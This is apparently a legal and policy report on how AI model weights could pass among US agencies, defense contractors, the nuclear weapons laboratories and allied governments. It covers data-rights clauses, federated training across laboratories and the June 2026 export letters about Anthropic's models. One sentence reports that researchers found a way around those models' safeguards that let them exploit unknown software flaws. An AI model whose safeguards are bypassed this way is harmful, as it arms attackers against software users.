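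If a contract lacks the clause, the recipient must first sign the department's standard use and non-disclosure agreement. For restricted software, the agreement requires the recipient to tell the owner promptly what it received, when and where, and which government office provided it. The recipient must also destroy every copy within 30 days of the agreement's end date. A developer could enforce this requirement for its weights only if it could find out that someone had kept a copy.

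These are defense rules. They cover the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the CIA or the Commerce Department.

### What if a rival holds the integration contract?

Suppose the Army has an unencrypted copy of one developer's weights and hires a competing developer to connect the model to the Army's logistics software. The competitor's engineers have clearances, and the Army decides that they need the weights to install the model.

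The competitor can't qualify as a support contractor, but it may still be able to receive the weights under a service contract, because the ban on competitors applies only to support contractors. The government may release restricted software to a company on a service contract so that the software can be "combined with, adapted to, or merged with other computer programs", which describes integration work well.

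The competitor's right to the file then depends on how the rules classify weights. The department's definition of software covers programs and "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced". Weights fit this reasonably well, since the model can't run without them. But a file of numbers also resembles a database, which the rules exclude from software. A lawyer for the developer could argue that the weights are technical data, meaning recorded scientific or technical information. That category has no exception for integration.

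The government's rights also depend on whether the developer has offered the software to the public. If it has, the software is commercial, and the license determines what the government may do with it. Most developers sell access to a model but keep the weights, so the weights may not count as commercial.

| How the rules treat the weights | Could the rival receive them for integration? | Who must tell the developer? |
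|---|---|---|
| Noncommercial software with a restricted-rights legend | Yes, under a service contract | The agency, and also the rival if it signed the standard agreement |
| Privately funded technical data with a restrictive legend | Not without the developer's written permission | The agency has to ask first |
| Commercial software | Only if the license allows it | Whoever the license names, if anyone |
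| Noncommercial software delivered under a contract without a legend | Presumably yes | Nobody |

With only restricted rights, the Army would have trouble using the model. Those rights let it run a program on only one computer at a time unless the contract allows more, and the 2-terabyte model needs two servers. The Army would therefore have to negotiate broader rights, and the developer could use that negotiation to ask for a ban on access by competitors.

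A firm that resells a competitor's models is harder to classify. An ordinary sales agreement probably doesn't make the firm an affiliate of the competitor, but the firm might itself count as a direct competitor, since it offers the government the same type of service. If it isn't a direct competitor, it could qualify as a support contractor on an advisory contract.

Conflict-of-interest rules might stop the Army from hiring the competitor. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* lists three kinds of organizational conflict that have emerged from case law: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. Unequal access fits best, because the competitor would see a rival's most valuable secret and could later bid against that rival. Impaired objectivity might also fit, since a company that sells its own model has little reason to make a rival's model work smoothly.

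These rules are unsettled. In January 2025, officials proposed moving them to a new subpart of the FAR and adding definitions of the three kinds of conflict (Federal Register, 2025). The overhaul of the FAR then left the proposal out, and the Department of Commerce (2025) told its contracting officers that later policy would deal with it. The older rules in FAR Part 9 seem to remain in use. They give the contracting officer much discretion, and the officer might accept a "firewall" between the integration team and the engineers who build the competitor's models. A firewall can keep the file in one place, but integration engineers who move to another team will still remember what they learned.

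The overhauled FAR also requires some contractors to collect non-disclosure agreements from each "covered employee" and to forbid using nonpublic information for personal gain, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. This rule is about private profit by employees, so it would do little to stop a company from using what its staff had learned.

### Would the developer find out, and could it sue?

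For restricted software, the Army has to tell the developer which contractor received the weights. This notice has no deadline and can come after the release. The 30-day limit applies only to support contractors. If the competitor's contract contains clause 7994, the competitor doesn't have to sign the standard agreement, so the developer may depend entirely on the Army to tell it about the release.

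Congress is now less likely to uncover sharing that an agency failed to report. Crowell & Moring reports that an executive order of November 20, 2026 requires contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

A developer that did find out could sue the competitor directly, even though the two companies have no contract. Clause 7994 makes the company named on the legend a third-party beneficiary, so it can enforce the promise the competitor made to the government. The developer could also sue anyone to whom the competitor passed the weights.

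The clause mentions suits over "unauthorized duplication, release, or disclosure" but not misuse. If the competitor's engineers studied the model's design and borrowed ideas for their own, without making or sharing an extra copy, the developer might have to rely on trade secret law. The standard agreement protects the developer better here because it allows a suit for any breach and forbids the recipient to enhance or reverse engineer restricted software, which would arguably rule out fine-tuning. But the developer has no right to insist on that agreement when the contract already contains the clause. The developer would also need evidence, and engineers leave few traces when they reuse an idea.

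### What changes if the weights carry no legend?

Nearly all of these protections depend on the legend, which identifies the limits that apply to the contractor and the company that can sue. Under the department's rules for noncommercial software, officials presume that software delivered under a contract came with unlimited rights if it has no restrictive markings, and they may release it without restriction. A competitor could then receive the weights without signing anything, and nobody would have to tell the developer.

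This could easily happen in a compelled transfer. A company normally lists its restrictions in its offer, before the government awards the contract. A developer acting under an order may never have made an offer, and its lawyers may be busy fighting the order. If the developer leaves out the legend by mistake, it has six months to ask permission to add one. It must accept that the government is not liable for anything disclosed in the meantime, and the contracting officer should normally refuse if the weights have already left the government without restrictions.

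Even a properly marked file can lose its legend. The standard instructions place the legend on the storage container or transmittal document, or in the electronic transfer, and require anyone who copies the material to copy the legend too. But the legend may be in a separate file that the model doesn't need to run, so an engineer who copied only the weights would leave it behind.

A developer can also claim too much in its markings. The department may remove a marking that departs from the authorized wording if the company doesn't correct it within 60 days. In a dispute over commercial technical data, the federal appeals court that hears contract cases held that companies may not use markings that impair the government's rights, according to a law firm's alert, *Recent Federal Circuit Decision Highlights the Need for Federal Contractors*. A marking that forbids all disclosure outside the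 Army could fail for this reason if the Army had a right to share the weights with support contractors.

If the government instead takes the weights by an order that creates no contract, it would have trouble relying on the presumption of unlimited rights, which covers material delivered "under a contract". The statute that opens technical data to support contractors has the same limit. But the developer would also lack the negotiated terms that might have kept a competitor from getting access, and the federal crime of disclosing trade secrets applies only weakly to contractor staff.

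The developer should attach a restricted-rights legend anyway, because clause 7994 applies to software that a contractor receives from the government with such a legend, however the government obtained the software. Officials could object that the legend has a line for a contract number and the developer has none to enter. But until they removed the legend, a contractor that received the marked weights under this clause would have a duty not to pass them on, and the developer would have a basis for suing if it did.

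## Could the nuclear and defense laboratories hold and exchange copies?

Contractors also run the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2025, OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to one of them, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, by agreement. Los Alamos and two sister laboratories also trained a shared model that year by sending its weights back and forth. So the laboratories can hold copies and have the means to exchange them, but whether they may exchange a vendor's copy depends on unpublished terms.

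### Who runs the laboratories?

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and private organizations run all but one of them under management contracts. The department owns the sites and the computers, while the contractors employ the scientists. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore are the weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the Energy Department.

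In law, the contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The Defense Department also uses FFRDCs, including Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs several FFRDCs for different agencies. The military also has laboratories staffed by federal employees, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, which are part of the Defense Department.

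The main rule on FFRDCs has long been known as FAR 35.017. Crowell & Moring's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the overhaul of the regulation moved the rule to sections 35.401 to 35.409. Agencies use the new text as a deviation until formal rulemaking, and the Department of Energy (2025) has posted its own copy.

Section 35.402 of the *FAR Overhaul* gives an FFRDC "special access" to government and supplier data, "including sensitive and proprietary information". In return, the center must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. It must not use its privileged access to compete with private companies.

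An agency with a plaintext copy of a developer's weights could cite this rule to justify giving the weights to an FFRDC, because the developer is a supplier and its weights are proprietary. But the rule describes a general relationship and doesn't mention licenses. If the agency had promised to keep the weights inside the government, it probably couldn't rely on the words "special access" to break that promise.

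The rule protects the developer less than the rules on support contractors do. An FFRDC owes its duties to its sponsor, and nothing in these sections requires anyone to tell a supplier that a center has its data. A defense center's contract may also contain the clause that lets the owner of marked software sue a contractor that leaks it. That is a Defense Department clause, so it would not ordinarily bind Los Alamos' operator.

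The ban on competing covers the FFRDC but not its parent company's other businesses, so Honeywell can bid for AI contracts even though Sandia can't. The regulation relies on separation to stop information from passing between the two, so an industrial firm must run its FFRDC as an autonomous organization or a distinct unit.

An FFRDC can also work for agencies other than its sponsor, if the sponsor allows it and private companies can't do the work. The CIA could therefore send a model to Livermore for testing, and the laboratory would then have a copy that its sponsor had never obtained.

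### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on January 30, 2025. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

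In May, an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026. The model was o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest. Staff installed it on Venado, which has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and 920 that have only ordinary processors.

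The weights were on a classified machine by the end of August, though accounts differ slightly on when Venado moved to a secure network. Vox reported that scientists first used the system for many kinds of research and that the move happened in August. An announcement of August 28 by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado moved "earlier this year" and described o3 as now running there. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text.

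The laboratory wanted the model for nuclear weapons research, including studies of how plutonium ages. Scientists at all three laboratories use it from their desktop computers, much as other people use a chatbot. Venado is not connected to the wider internet. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on" the model.

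Grider's remark matters here because a laboratory whose scientists depend on a model has reason to keep a spare copy and to resist giving the model up. The move also cut off some unclassified projects that had been using Venado. Los Alamos plans to use a new machine, Vision, for unclassified work and another, Mission, for weapons research. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both. If the laboratory wants an OpenAI model on either machine, it will need another copy or a connection to an existing one.

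### Who may copy or remove the weights?

OpenAI and the laboratories have said where the weights went and who may use the model. They have not published the agreement, so the public doesn't know who may copy the weights.

The closest thing to a published term is OpenAI's statement that its support for nuclear security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations with OpenAI researchers who have security clearances. This may give the company some influence over how scientists use the model, but it is unclear whether OpenAI can veto a use. Reviewing uses would not by itself stop an administrator from copying the weights.

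It isn't known who holds the encryption keys, if there are any, or whose staff have administrator accounts. It also isn't known whether Los Alamos may back up the weights, train them further or install them on another machine, or whether it must destroy them when the agreement ends. It is unclear whether Microsoft supplied only software for running the model or helps control access to the weights.

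Los Alamos may have an unencrypted copy of the weights, or it may only host a managed installation. The laboratory runs the machine, which suggests that its administrators could reach the file. But a company that sent its weights under armed guard may also have kept the encryption keys. The briefcases are weak evidence of that, because they protected the weights from theft in transit, not from access by laboratory staff.

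It is unclear who signed the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI described an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories", which are not companies that can sign contracts. The signatory could be Triad, which operates Los Alamos, the Energy Department, or both. If only Triad holds the license, the department might need OpenAI's permission to move the weights to Sandia, which has a different operator. If the department holds it, the license might already allow the transfer.

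Scientists at Livermore and Sandia can query the copy on Venado without their laboratories having copies of their own. There is no public evidence that anyone has sent the weights to either laboratory.

The classified network makes it harder to copy the weights to an unclassified machine, because security staff normally treat any drive from a classified computer as classified, whatever is on it. These restrictions do little to prevent copying between classified machines, and they would also make it hard for OpenAI to retrieve the weights or check that the laboratory had deleted them.

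If Los Alamos trained o3 further on weapons data, the new weights could fall under stricter rules. Most secret information about nuclear weapon design is Restricted Data, a category that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act. The executive order that lets agencies pass classified information to one another does not override that act. Vox reported that o3 has access to sensitive weapons data, but it may just read documents to answer questions, which would leave its weights unchanged.

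OpenAI signed a broader memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department in December 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described it as a framework for sharing information, with separate agreements to follow for particular projects. Those later agreements would therefore contain the terms for any newer model at a laboratory.

### How three laboratories trained one model

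While o3 ran on Venado, the three weapons laboratories were building a prototype model, Chandler, that depended on moving weights between sites.

Each laboratory has data that it can't easily share with the others, so the researchers used federated learning, which lets several sites train a model together while each keeps its data on site. They started from models whose weights anyone may download, first versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and later a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from the chipmaker Nvidia.

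Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, describes the main method, federated averaging. A central server coordinates the work:

1. The server sends the same starting weights to all three laboratories.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own data. The three copies drift apart, because each has learned from different documents.
3. Each laboratory sends its changed weights back to the server but keeps its documents.
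4. The server averages the three copies, one parameter at a time, to make a single new model.
5. The server sends the new model to the laboratories, and the next round begins.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and training changes it to 0.52 at Sandia, 0.47 at Los Alamos and 0.54 at Livermore. The simple average is

(0.52 + 0.47 + 0.54) ÷ 3 = 0.51.

The server does the same for every other parameter. In the standard version of the method, a site with more data counts for more. If Sandia had half of the data and the others a quarter each, the result would be

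(0.5 × 0.52) + (0.25 × 0.47) + (0.25 × 0.54) = 0.5125.

The laboratories also tried a variant called swarm learning, in which they exchange weights directly and a randomly chosen site averages them. That site needs enough memory to hold several copies at once, so the researchers preferred a central server for the larger models.

To test the method, the laboratories split about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public scientific papers three ways and trained for eight rounds. Training the 8-billion-parameter model this way took 28 hours, compared with 45 hours when one site trained on all the data. Training on Sandia's third alone took 15 hours, so much of the federated run went to other tasks, such as exchanging weights and waiting in the queue for a supercomputer. In August 2026 the federated run of the 70-billion-parameter model was still in progress. The laboratories have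 also used some of their own data, including about 150 million tokens at Sandia.

A copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes. If three laboratories each send and receive one in every round, eight rounds move

130 gigabytes × 6 × 8 = 6,240 gigabytes,

or about 6 terabytes. That is three times the size of the 2-terabyte model described earlier. A network that can handle such a training run could also carry a large vendor's model from one laboratory to another.

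Federated learning keeps documents at the laboratory that holds them, but the shared model could still reproduce passages from them at another laboratory. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* lists preventing this among the research the project still has to do.

### Could they do the same with a vendor's model?

The laboratories needed an agreement as well as software to share weights, so executives of NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program at the three sites signed a memorandum of understanding. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the program at Sandia, said the memorandum put their data management and "weight-transfer protocols" into one document.

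That memorandum addresses questions that would otherwise slow any exchange, such as who may open a connection and how each site must protect what it receives. The license was not a serious obstacle for Chandler, because Meta and Nvidia publish these weights for others to download and modify. For o3, the three laboratories would need rights that only OpenAI could give them, so an agreement among themselves would not be enough.

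Chandler shows that a vendor's refusal might soon be the main barrier to such transfers. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the wider project as an effort to build models for nuclear weapons work, with a common framework for sharing and evaluating them. Other Energy Department laboratories are developing similar tools. APPFL (2025), a federated learning software project, reports that researchers have trained a model across four of the department's supercomputers at once, moving it across strict network boundaries.

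The method could also make laboratories want more copies. Scientists at three sites can share one copy of o3 if they only ask it questions. To train it together, as they trained Chandler, they would need weights at each site that the site could read and change. Each laboratory would have a complete model at the end of every round, and engineers would probably save intermediate versions to restart from after a failure. A vendor that agreed to one federated project could have dozens of files to track.

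More sites would also give thieves more targets. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that each new partner or cloud connection gives foreign hackers another way in, and that they will attack whichever partner has the weakest security. It is mainly about the less restricted systems around the weapons networks, so it is a stronger argument against copies on unclassified research machines than against the copy on Venado.

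A shared cloud could reduce the need for copies. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud environment for Secret and Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). Many sites could remotely query one copy of a model there, as three sites already do with Venado. It is not publicly known whether any vendor's model runs on the NNSA cloud.

### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' biggest AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It could bring many more companies' models into the laboratories. According to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026), it was a $5 billion effort by July 2026, and Los Alamos and Sandia were to lead 13 of its projects. The team behind Chandler is adapting its system to train scientific models for the mission.

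The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the energy secretary to build a shared platform of supercomputers, data and AI models. Section 5(c), on outside partners, calls for standard "model-sharing agreements" and clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. It also requires strict vetting and cybersecurity rules for outsiders who use the government's data, models or computers.

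These provisions do little for a developer that brings an existing model. The policies on ownership and trade secrets cover intellectual property "developed under the Mission", which doesn't include a company's earlier weights. The security rules mainly protect federal assets from the partners, but a developer would also want its own assets protected at the laboratories. Its agreement would have to provide that protection, since the order gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court.

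A July 2026 clause in the *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) of Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, shows what such an agreement may contain. The clause covers work under one Genesis funding call and defines "AI artifacts" to include a model's weights. Before a proprietary project starts, the partners must normally sign a "bridge agreement" that divides up the rights in any artifacts they create.

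The clause lets a company put a notice on confidential data that it developed at its own expense. Under the notice, the government needs the company's written permission to disclose the data outside the government, except to support contractors, "including, but not limited to, DOE/NNSA laboratories, plants, and sites". The Energy Department could therefore pass marked data from one laboratory to another without asking the company, but the receiving laboratory would have to accept a ban on further use and disclosure.

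This notice might not cover a developer's weights, because it applies to data "other than computer software". The clause defines restricted software separately but supplies no notice for it. The government gets unlimited rights in delivered data that lacks an authorized marking, so a developer whose weights count as software should settle their protection in the bridge agreement before delivering them.

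Different terms apply to what the partners make together. A company can protect "model data" from the project for up to five years, or longer if the department agrees, and then the government gets unlimited rights. If a laboratory and a developer retrained the developer's model during the project, the result would be a complete, usable model containing most of what the developer had put into the original. It might also count as model data. If it did, the government could eventually give it to anyone, unless the bridge agreement prevented this. A five-year-old model would be far behind the frontier, but its weights could still reveal design choices the developer wanted to keep secret.

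## What decides whether an allied government may receive a copy?

An agency that sends weights to a US laboratory keeps them under American law. If it sends them to an allied government, two more sets of US rules apply. Foreign disclosure rules govern whether officials may give classified information to another government, and export law governs whether an item may leave the country. Neither lets the developer block the transfer. Export law can stop a developer from serving foreign customers while letting an agency send its own copy of the same model abroad without a license.

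### What the Five Eyes promised to exchange

The most likely foreign recipients are the other Five Eyes governments. The Five Eyes partnership is based on the UKUSA agreement, which the United States and Britain signed in March 1946, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The two governments extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. It covers signals intelligence, which agencies produce by intercepting and studying foreign communications. The main partners are the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ.

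The newest public version of the UKUSA Agreement dates from 1955, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that challenged Britain's refusal to disclose its records on the agreement. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) also includes a redraft that representatives of the two agencies had informally agreed by October 1956. The current terms may well differ, but the redraft is good evidence of how the partners understood their duties.

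Under the redraft, the partners exchange the products of their interception work, including raw messages, decrypted texts and translations. This exchange is "unrestricted on all work undertaken", and one partner can exclude something only if the other agrees. They also exchange information about their methods and techniques, but either partner may withhold some of it when its "special interests" require. The withholding partner must notify the other and describe what it is holding back well enough to convey its significance.

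The promise to exchange products doesn't cover a commercial model, because the model isn't intercepted intelligence. GCHQ would have a better argument for receiving a copy if the NSA used the model to translate intercepted calls. The partners also promised to hand over, without waiting for a request, any "technical material" that they had "acquired or produced". Technical material covers data about "equipment as used in or designed for" communications intelligence. "Acquired" could include a vendor's product, and "used in" could include a general-purpose tool.

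The NSA could reply that sharing data about a machine does not mean handing over the machine itself. In the 1950s an agency could send its partner the drawings of a codebreaking machine and keep the machine. That distinction is hard to apply to a model, because a complete record of its weights is a working copy. But the redraft also lets the agencies arrange the handover of any "device or apparatus" case by case, as a gift, loan, sale or rental. The NSA could also invoke its special interests, although GCHQ would learn from the required notice that the NSA had the copy.

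Under the redraft, an agency that receives a device may owe royalties to private owners even if the agency that supplied it does not. So an order that let the NSA use a developer's weights for free would not by itself excuse GCHQ from paying.

The other three partners have a weaker claim than Britain. An older appendix to the UKUSA agreement generally limits the technical material they receive to what the director of the NSA or GCHQ considers relevant to their tasks. The agreement would not apply to a copy that the Army held for logistics or the Energy Department held for weapons research. An ally could cite UKUSA when asking the NSA for a model, but the agreement probably doesn't entitle it to one.

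### How the Pentagon decides

If the Defense Department controls a classified copy, an ally's request falls under the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1). The presidential memorandum behind the policy treats classified military information as a national asset, according to DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook for officials who work on arms sales and military aid. Under the memorandum, the United States may share such information only for a clearly defined benefit and only with a recipient that will protect it to substantially the same degree.

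The Department of Defense applies the policy internally through Directive 5230.11, *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). In 2024, DSCU still instructed officials in its textbook to follow the directive for classified transfers.

An ally's request would normally reach a foreign disclosure officer. The Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* describes these officers as their commands' single point of contact for sharing information with foreign governments. They may approve some releases themselves and must coordinate others. Under the directive, officials can approve the release of information only if their own part of the department originated it, and only up to a set classification level.

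So if the NSA obtained and classified the weights and then gave a copy to the Army, an Army officer could not approve sending them to Britain. The directive also prohibits disclosing information that another department originated unless that department consents. By default, sharing between US agencies does not require such consent.

The directive sorts military information into eight categories, and an official may have authority over one but not another. A model in daily use resembles Category 2, which covers equipment in service and the information needed to operate it. But weights also resemble Category 4, which covers production information, because anyone who has them can make more copies. An official who treated them as ordinary equipment could unintentionally give an ally the ability to produce them.

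The release must then meet five criteria:

1. It is consistent with US foreign policy toward the recipient.
2. It is consistent with US military security, including the risk if the technology leaks.
3. The recipient will protect the information substantially as well as the United States does.
4. The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The release is limited to what its purpose requires.

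Any Five Eyes government should easily meet the first criterion, and most likely the third, because the partners already keep many of one another's secrets. The second is harder to meet for weights than for most equipment, because a thief could make more copies of them.

The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet for an ally that wants a copy of the weights. If British analysts need a model's answers, the United States could give them accounts on an American server, so Britain would have to show why that isn't enough. For example, it might need to run the model on an isolated network or train the model on secrets that Britain won't send to Washington.

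Officials can approve options between releasing a plaintext copy and refusing the request. When the department delegates authority to disclose a system, its standard letter can specify "allowable forms for software" and list items that officers may release only as finished assemblies. For a model, such a letter could permit a managed installation whose keys stay with American staff.

If a release fails a criterion or exceeds the delegated level, the defense secretary, the deputy secretary or an interagency committee must approve an exception. The request must cover how easily the recipient could reverse engineer the technology and which other governments have similar technology. The committee should get ten working days to consider the request.

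This process is shorter during actual or imminent hostilities. The head of a major US command may disclose information up to Top Secret to a participating allied force if combined combat operations require it. The commander then notifies the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the committee's chair can limit further disclosures. An ally that had already received the weights would have a complete model, so limiting later disclosures would do little to change that.

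### The intelligence agencies' rules

The CIA and other intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 403 when they share national intelligence with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the directive's policy of sharing when this is lawful and "clearly in the national interest". Sharing should also have a specific purpose and generally last for a limited time.

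Directive 403 distinguishes "disclosure", in which the foreign government does not keep a copy, from "release", in which it does. Letting British analysts query a model on an American server resembles disclosure, while sending them the weights is a release. A time limit works much better for server access, because the United States can close an account but can't easily confirm that an ally has deleted every copy of the weights.

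Directive 403 probably doesn't cover a vendor's weights. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* applies to information the intelligence agencies disseminate and analysis they produce, and a commercial model is neither. A model that an agency has retrained on intelligence reports comes closer to qualifying, since it may be able to reproduce them. Even if the directive doesn't apply, a classified copy falls under the general classification order. According to DSCU, that order requires officials who send classified information outside the executive branch to make sure it gets equivalent protection.

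Markings show what an agency has decided about foreign recipients. "NOFORN" bars release to foreign nationals, while "REL TO" introduces a list of countries that may receive the material. ODNI's *ICD 403* directs agencies to keep restrictive markings to the minimum necessary and to produce reports at a level they can share. A developer that wanted its weights marked NOFORN would therefore be requesting a marking that agencies are supposed to use sparingly. Even if an agency agreed, it could reverse that decision later.

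A retrained model could be subject to sharing restrictions that would not apply to the original weights. Its answers can take on the strictest markings in its training data, so one report marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) could make every answer unreleasable to Britain.

All these rules, including the National Disclosure Policy, apply only if the copy is classified. If an agency keeps the developer's original weights as an unclassified file, whether it may give an allied government a copy depends on its license and on export law.

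### Where the developer's consent matters

The Defense Department has a separate rule on releasing privately owned technical information to foreign governments. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the department considers whether the owner consents, but it can release the information without consent in some circumstances, such as when there is too little time to ask, or when the owner refuses and "the best interests of the United States would be served by the release". A developer could object to sending its weights to Australia, but officials could override the objection by finding that the release would serve American interests.

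Under the rule, the department normally releases information "for information only" first, and later gives permission to manufacture something from it or use it for defense. This works for an engine blueprint, which engineers can study before anyone builds the engine. But an ally would learn little from the weights without running the model, and running it for military work would count as using it for defense. The department would have to consider the release and the permission together, or withhold the weights until it was ready to permit their use.

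A companion rule, reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, covers cases where the receiving government uses or discloses a company's information. The company should get "prompt, just and effective compensation" for the use and any resulting damage if the applicable law entitles it to compensation. The two governments may arrange which of them is liable.

These rules carry out agreements with particular governments and long predate AI. A developer would have to show that an agreement covered the recipient and that weights counted as "technical information", which they probably would. Even then, the developer could claim compensation but could not stop the transfer.

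### The export letters of June 2026

Exporting information requires permission separate from the approval to disclose it. The Defense Department reviews transfers, but only the State and Commerce departments can authorize them, according to DSCU. State controls weapons and other "defense articles" under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Commerce controls most other goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations. A general-purpose model falls under Commerce's rules, but a version that a contractor had trained to guide missiles could be a defense article.

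Giving a foreigner access to weights is probably a release of controlled technology, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes in passing. But not every export needs a license. The Biden administration tried in January 2025 to put the weights of advanced models on Commerce's control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Because the list had no entry for weights, a developer could probably have sent its weights to the British government without a license in early 2026.

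Commerce can change this for a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, telling it that particular exports now need a license. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. It required a license to export the models or give any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The reported concern was that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use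 the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously supports a license requirement that also covered Canada and Britain. Commerce had long advised companies that using software through the cloud, without receiving the software or its source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions with this advice, and to a pending bill in Congress that would add the missing power to regulate such use. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

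These objections would be much weaker if Anthropic had been sending its weights abroad. Critics argue that a user who reads a model's answers never receives the technology, but a government that receives the weights clearly does. Commerce therefore has a stronger claim to control transfers of the weights than to control the remote access it cut off.

Lutnick loosened the requirement on June 26 in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but it kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved Lutnick's right to change the list at any time. Commerce withdrew the license requirement on June 30, allowing the models to return. S&P Global (2026) described the outcome as a partial reversal, so some conditions may have survived.

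Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the June 12 letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Ordinary license applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. So Commerce could cut off allied governments' access to a model without the agreement of the departments that manage those alliances.

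### Do export controls bind the government itself?

The June letter restricted what Anthropic could do. An agency with its own copy of the model would have been much freer to share it, because both sets of export rules allow for the government's own transfers.

The eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* contains the Commerce Department's exception to export licensing. A US agency needs no license to send an item abroad for its own official use, or to carry out a US program with a foreign government if that program is authorized by law and subject to presidential control by other means. Signals intelligence cooperation between the NSA and GCHQ would probably qualify. The exception also covers some contractor staff, including employees of federally funded research and development centers, when they work in a government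 facility or under a government employee's direct supervision.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic probably doesn't override this exception, though a developer might argue that it does. It would be surprising if an order to one company implicitly canceled an agency's authority to run its own programs abroad. In any case, the president could settle a dispute between Commerce and the NSA without going to court.

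The government can also have the developer deliver the copy. Commerce's rule authorizes exports that the Defense or Energy Department requests or directs in writing. Such a directive would remove the need for a license, but it would not by itself oblige the developer to hand over anything. For that, the department would need a contract or legal authority under a statute such as the Defense Production Act.

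A separate part of the rule lets companies export many items to friendly governments without a license. It excludes several kinds of items, including certain "cybersecurity items". Officials might try to classify a model that writes working exploits as one of these, though it isn't clear that a general-purpose model qualifies. In practice, this provision didn't help allied governments in June, because Anthropic had turned off the service for everyone.

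If the model counts as a defense article under the State Department's arms export rules (ITAR), eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government* lets an agency send it abroad without a license under a binding international agreement, a lawful foreign assistance or sales program, or certain defense cooperation programs. A company can make the transfer at the agency's written direction. The exemption covers only the ITAR, so an agency sending classified weights would still need foreign disclosure approval.

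| Who sends the weights to an ally | Under Commerce's rules | Under the State Department's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, for its own business | License needed if a list entry or letter requires one | License needed unless an exemption applies |
| A US agency, for a lawful joint program | No license | No license if the program fits one of the permitted types |
| The developer, on an agency's written instructions | No license if the Defense or Energy Department gives the instructions | No license if the agency could have made the transfer itself |
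| A US agency, merely passing on a company's shipment | The government exception doesn't apply | The government exemption doesn't apply |

Australia and Britain also benefit from AUKUS, their defense technology pact with the United States. eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets out an ITAR exemption for transfers among the three countries. Their national government departments qualify automatically, but companies must register or get approval as authorized users. The exemption does not cover Canada or New Zealand.

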